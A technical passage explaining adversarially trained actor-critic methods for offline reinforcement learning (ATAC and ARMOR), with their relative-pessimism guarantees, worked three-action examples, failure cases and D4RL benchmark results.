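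These causes reinforce each other, and the experiments do not show how much each contributes. The value estimate is likely to be wrong in positions that training never visits, and a wrong estimate keeps any search that depends on it from finding the attack. A new adversary can still find the attack because it starts from random weights and learns from its actual wins against the frozen program, regardless of the program's own estimates.

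## Improving on a logged policy with an adversarial critic

No proof covered the trained networks in the experiments with robots, cars and Go programs. One guarantee does allow function approximation, but for the more modest goal of improving on a policy that is already in use. The learner cannot experiment and has only a log of an earlier policy's states, actions, rewards and next states. Researchers call this offline reinforcement learning, and it suits fields such as healthcare, where trying an untested policy could do harm.

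A policy trained only on a fixed log can do worse than the policy that produced the log. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a 2019 experiment in which this happened to DDPG and SAC, even when the logging policy was mediocre. A critic's value estimates are unreliable for actions missing from the log, and a policy that maximises those estimates will favour actions whose values are overestimated. The usual remedy is pessimism, which means assuming the worst about anything the log doesn't determine. According to *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025), methods without pessimism need a log that covers every policy under consideration, whereas a pessimistic method can compete with any single policy that the log covers well.

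*Adversarially Trained Actor Critic for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Cheng, Xie and colleagues, 2022) presents ATAC, a method that treats pessimism as a game. The defender is the new policy, and the adversary is a critic that looks for the least favourable value function consistent with the log.

### A leader and a follower

Let π₀ be the logged policy and π the new one. The critic f(s, a) estimates the return from taking action a in state s and following π afterwards, and f(s, π) is the average of these estimates over π's own actions. The policy's score is

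L(π, f) = E[f(s, π) − f(s, a)]

where the average is over the states and actions in the log. The score measures how much better the critic rates π's actions than the logged ones.

A second quantity, the Bellman error B(π, f), measures how inconsistent the critic's estimates are with the logged data. If the critic is consistent, its estimate for a logged action equals, on average, the reward plus γ times its estimate for the next state. B is the mean squared departure from this rule. For each policy π, the critic f^π minimises L(π, f) + βB(π, f), and the policy maximises L(π, f^π). A smaller β allows the critic to be more pessimistic, but its estimates may then be less consistent with the log.

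Cheng and colleagues call this a Stackelberg game, a term from economics for a game in which a leader commits to a choice and a follower responds. The policy is the leader, so each candidate policy is evaluated by the critic that is worst for it, which is the max-min order. The game is not exactly zero-sum, because the penalty βB appears only in the critic's objective.

Conservative Q-learning (CQL), an earlier pessimistic method, in effect reverses ATAC's order: it chooses a critic first, then derives the policy from it. When β is 0, CQL's critic may rate all actions in a state equally, so any policy can result, whereas ATAC imitates the logged policy.

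### Why the comparison is relative

*Bellman-consistent Pessimism for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) presents a method that maximises a pessimistic estimate of the policy's own return. ATAC modifies this method by measuring the return relative to the logged policy. A made-up example shows why. A controller makes one choice per episode. Action A earns 0.8, B 0.4 and C 0. The logged policy picks A and B half the time each, so it earns 0.6 on average, and the log has no data on C. The critic can assign any value from 0 to 1 to each action.

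| β | Relative: shares of A, B, C | True return | Absolute: shares of A, B, C | True return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50%, 50%, 0% | 0.60 | any | 0 to 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 55%, 45%, 0% | 0.62 | 20%, 10%, 70% | 0.20 |
| 1 | 60%, 40%, 0% | 0.64 | 40%, 20%, 40% | 0.40 |
| 5 | 100%, 0%, 0% | 0.80 | 100%, 0%, 0% | 0.80 |

With absolute pessimism, the critic lowers its estimate of an action's value the more the policy uses that action. At β = 1, using A more than 40% of the time would lower the policy's estimated return, so the policy puts its remaining probability on C, whose estimated value is already 0. With relative pessimism, the critic would have to lower its estimate of the logged policy too, so lowering every estimate doesn't make the learned policy look worse by comparison. Both versions find the best policy when β is 5, but only the relative version is safe at every setting of β, which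 matters because a designer without access to the environment has no reliable way to choose it.

### From a score of zero to real improvement

The guarantee depends on an identity that links the score to the true return. Let Q^π(s, a) be the true return from taking action a in state s and then following π, and let V^π(s) be the true return from following π throughout. At step t of an episode under the logged policy, the advantage of π's action over the logged one is, on average,

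V^π(s_t) − Q^π(s_t, a_t) = V^π(s_t) − γV^π(s_{t+1}) − r_t

Multiply this by γᵗ and add up all the steps. Every V term except the first cancels, which leaves the return of π minus the return of π₀. If the log weights later steps by the same discount, then

L(π, Q^π) = (1 − γ)(J(π) − J(π₀))

where J is the return in the environment that produced the log. This is the performance-difference identity. The rest of the proof takes two steps:

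1. Imitating π₀ scores zero with every critic, because the score then compares π₀'s actions with themselves. If π₀ is in the policy class, the best policy π̂ therefore scores at least zero.
2. The true value function Q^π has no Bellman error. If it is in the critic class, the critic could have chosen it, so the critic's actual choice satisfies L(π, f^π) + βB(π, f^π) ≤ L(π, Q^π). Since B is never negative, L(π, f^π) is no higher than L(π, Q^π) either.

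Together these give

0 ≤ L(π̂, f^π̂) ≤ L(π̂, Q^π̂) = (1 − γ)(J(π̂) − J(π₀))

The new policy is therefore at least as good as the logged one for every β, a property that Cheng and colleagues call robust policy improvement. In the example, the score at β = 1 is 0.02 and the true gain is 0.04. This holds even if the critic is inaccurate and the log covers no policy better than π₀. The same proof would work if the policy's objective included the penalty βB, which would make the game exactly zero-sum.

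This guarantees improvement over a baseline in the same environment, the fourth of the claims separated at the start. It does not guarantee resistance to disturbances, because the critic is used only in the training calculation and never pushes the robot or alters its sensors. Suppose wear reduces the reward for A from 0.8 to 0.1 after the log was made. The policy that always picks A now earns 0.1, while the logged policy earns 0.25.

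Training a policy on logged data to withstand a real opponent may also require broader coverage. *Adversarially Trained Weighted Actor-Critic for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) cites a 2022 result that covering a single policy is not enough for offline min-max games.

### When a premise fails

The proof has four premises, and the three-action example shows what can happen without each of them:

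- The policy class contains the logged policy. Suppose the new policy must always pick the same action. With β = 1, the best available score is −0.3, for always picking A. The score is still a valid lower bound, but it now permits a loss of up to 0.3, although the true change here is a gain of 0.2. *Optimization Solution Functions as Deterministic Policies for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses ATAC's objective with deterministic policies, so this proof would not cover a logged policy that randomises.
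- The critic class contains the true value function of the policy that training returns. If the only available critic rates B at 1 and the other actions at 0, the policy always picks B. Its score is 0.5, but its return falls by 0.2.
- Training solves the max-min problem. Suppose the critic has the right values for A and B but has not yet lowered an initial guess of 1 for C. Always picking C then scores 0.4, and the return falls by 0.6.
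- The log is large enough. If a few unlucky outcomes make B look better than A, a large β forces the critic to agree, and the policy moves towards B.

### Finite data and unfinished optimisation

The theoretical version of ATAC is a double loop that, in every round, finds the exact pessimistic critic for the current policy and then updates the policy with a no-regret method, such as multiplicative weights applied in each state. "No regret" means that, over many rounds, the policies do almost as well on average as the best fixed policy would against the same critics. Imitating the logged policy scores zero in every round, so the learned policies' average score cannot stay below zero.

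The output π̄ is a mixture that picks one of the K policies at random for each episode. With high probability, its shortfall from the logged policy satisfies

J(π₀) − J(π̄) ≤ O( V_max √(d/N)/(1 − γ) + βV_max² d/((1 − γ)N) ) + ε_opt

N is the number of logged steps, V_max is the largest possible return, and ε_opt is the average regret. The complexity d measures the size of the policy and critic classes. For finite classes, it is the logarithm of the ratio of the number of policy–critic pairs to the permitted failure probability. The first term comes from estimating the score on a sample. The second comes from estimating the Bellman error and grows with β, so very large values of β are unsafe on a finite log.

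The guarantee is meaningful in the limit, but a tight bound requires a lot of data and many rounds. Suppose γ = 0.99, rewards lie between 0 and 1, and d = 20, and ignore the constants hidden by the O. With a million logged steps, the first term alone allows return to fall by 45, out of a maximum of 100. Reducing that term to 1 takes two billion logged steps. With multiplicative weights and ten actions, reducing the regret term to 1 takes about 230 million rounds. Cheng and colleagues know of no-regret updates that are provably efficient in time and memory only for softmax policies with linear function approximation. With neural networks, the third premise therefore remains an assumption, and max-min problems with networks are hard in general.

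A second theorem addresses the more ambitious goal of competing with the best policy that the log covers. It requires a richer critic class and a β proportional to N^(2/3), and the error shrinks as 1/N^(1/3), so halving it takes eight times as much data. *Importance Weighted Actor-Critic for Optimal Conservative Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) attributes this slow rate to the squared Bellman error and proves that on some problems ATAC cannot achieve the faster, optimal rate of 1/√N. Its method achieves that rate by using a weighted average of unsquared Bellman errors. *Adversarially Trained Weighted Actor-Critic for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* combines this idea with relative pessimism for problems with safety constraints.

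### Results on logged robot data

The practical version of ATAC replaces the exact critic with two critic networks. The policy's step size is 1,000 times smaller than the critics', so that the critics stay close to their best response. It keeps a single policy network rather than a mixture of policies. Cheng and colleagues tested it on D4RL, a collection of logs from simulated robots. They chose β separately for each log by running the trained policies in the simulator, so the experiments were not fully offline.

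The table gives median scores over ten seeds, scaled so that a random policy scores 0 and an expert scores 100. "Medium" logs come from partly trained policies.

| Log | Logged policy | ATAC, last policy | ATAC, best checkpoint | Absolute version, last policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium | 44.2 | 85.6 | 102.8 | 94.8 |
| Half-cheetah, medium | 40.6 | 53.3 | 54.3 | 36.8 |
| Hopper, medium and expert | 64.7 | 111.9 | 112.6 | 46.5 |
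| Half-cheetah, medium and expert | 64.3 | 94.8 | 95.5 | 39.7 |
| Hand with hammer, expert | 96.3 | 126.9 | 128.4 | 99.2 |
| Hand moving a ball, expert | 101.6 | 99.4 | 106.5 | 74.3 |
| Hand with pen, human | 207.8 | 53.1 | 79.3 | 61.7 |
| Hand moving a ball, human | 86.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

ATAC's last policy beat the logged policy on 14 of the 16 logs that were not based on human demonstrations, and came within about two points of it on the other two. The absolute version beat the logged policy on 10 of the 16, even though its β was tuned separately. On all eight logs based on human demonstrations, ATAC and the other offline methods in the comparison did worse than the logged behaviour.

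Cheng and colleagues suspect that the first premise fails on the human logs. A person's next action may depend on earlier events, and a policy that sees only the current state cannot imitate that dependence. They did not test this explanation separately, and too little data could produce the same result.

The theory predicts improvement for a wide range of β. On one hopper log, ATAC's best checkpoint beat the logged policy for β from 0.01 to 10, while the absolute version's did so only in a narrow range. This test is lenient because it counts only the best of nine checkpoints and ignores any bad policies among the others.

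A stricter analysis pooled the policies from every β, every seed and the last 800 of 900 training epochs. The median policy was better than the logged one on 11 of the 16 logs and worse on the other five. On the expert hammer log, its return was 60% below the logged policy's. On the walker's "medium-replay" log, which includes data from earlier in training, at least 30% of the policies lost nearly all of the logged return. These failures show that the guarantee does not carry over to every network that training produces. They are consistent with the theorem, since the pool includes very large settings of β and policies from unfinished training.

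Cheng and colleagues suggest starting at β = 0 and raising it until performance drops. This is a sensible way to limit risk if imitation works on the log. On the human logs, even the policy trained at β = 0 would be worse than the existing policy.

### A baseline that did not produce the log

A designer may want to improve on a policy other than the one that produced the log, such as a hand-engineered driving rule. Bhardwaj, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Model for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, extend relative pessimism to this case. Their method, ARMOR, makes the adversary a model of the environment, which specifies both transitions and rewards. The adversary can choose any model that fits the log almost as well as the best-fitting one. If M_α is this set and π_ref is the baseline, the new policy is the π that maximises

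min over M in M_α of [J_M(π) − J_M(π_ref)]

The proof is even shorter than ATAC's. The baseline scores zero in every model, so the best policy scores at least zero. If the true environment is in M_α, that policy's true improvement is at least its score. Sampling error affects only the probability that M_α contains the true environment. The bound therefore has no separate error term that shrinks with N, as *ARMOR* (2022), an earlier version of the paper, notes. The proof still assumes that the model class contains the true environment, that the policy class contains the baseline, and that training solves the max-min problem.

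Bhardwaj and colleagues illustrate this with a row of five cells. The robot starts in the middle, and the reward is 0.1 at the left end and 1 at the right end. The log contains only moves to the left, while the baseline always goes right. An ordinary offline method learns to go left. ARMOR evaluates a policy that goes left in a model where going right earns a high reward, so the policy scores below zero relative to the baseline. The only safe choice is to copy the baseline wherever the log gives no information.

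A policy that is "at least as good" as the baseline may be the baseline itself. If the baseline is optimal in any model in M_α, no policy can beat it in that model, so no policy has a positive score. In the three-action example, a baseline that always picks C is optimal in a model where C has reward 1. The log does not rule out that model, so ARMOR can return the baseline unchanged even though it receives no reward. Running ARMOR again on its own output does not guarantee any further improvement.

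The choice of baseline therefore determines how useful the guarantee is and in what sense the policy is cautious. Suppose one action is known to return 0.4 and another could return anything from 0 to 1. The first has the higher worst-case return, 0.4 against 0. But the second has the lower worst-case regret, where regret is the shortfall from the best action. Its regret is at most 0.4, while the first action's could reach 0.6. Both criteria are special cases of relative pessimism, and Bhardwaj and colleagues argue that neither is better in general.

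The ARMOR paper tested its method on 14 D4RL logs, using a baseline that imitated expert data from outside the log. The new policy learned a correction to add to the baseline's action. By the paper's criterion of overlapping confidence intervals, ARMOR was no worse than the baseline on all 14 logs, and it was clearly better on five. The finding that it was no worse is weak evidence, since wide intervals overlap easily and a correction that stays close to zero would also pass. The five clear gains are more informative, especially because a near-expert baseline leaves little room for improvement.

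Bhardwaj and colleagues warn that the improvement guarantee fails if the adversary is far from solving its minimisation problem. In a separate experiment, they trained ARMOR with adversarial critics but a non-adversarial model. On the hopper's medium log, the score fell only from 101.4 to 100.4. On its more varied medium-replay log, the score fell from 97.1 to 82.7, and the standard deviation over seeds rose from 4.8 to 23.1. In these tests, the adversarial model affected the reliability of training more than the best scores.
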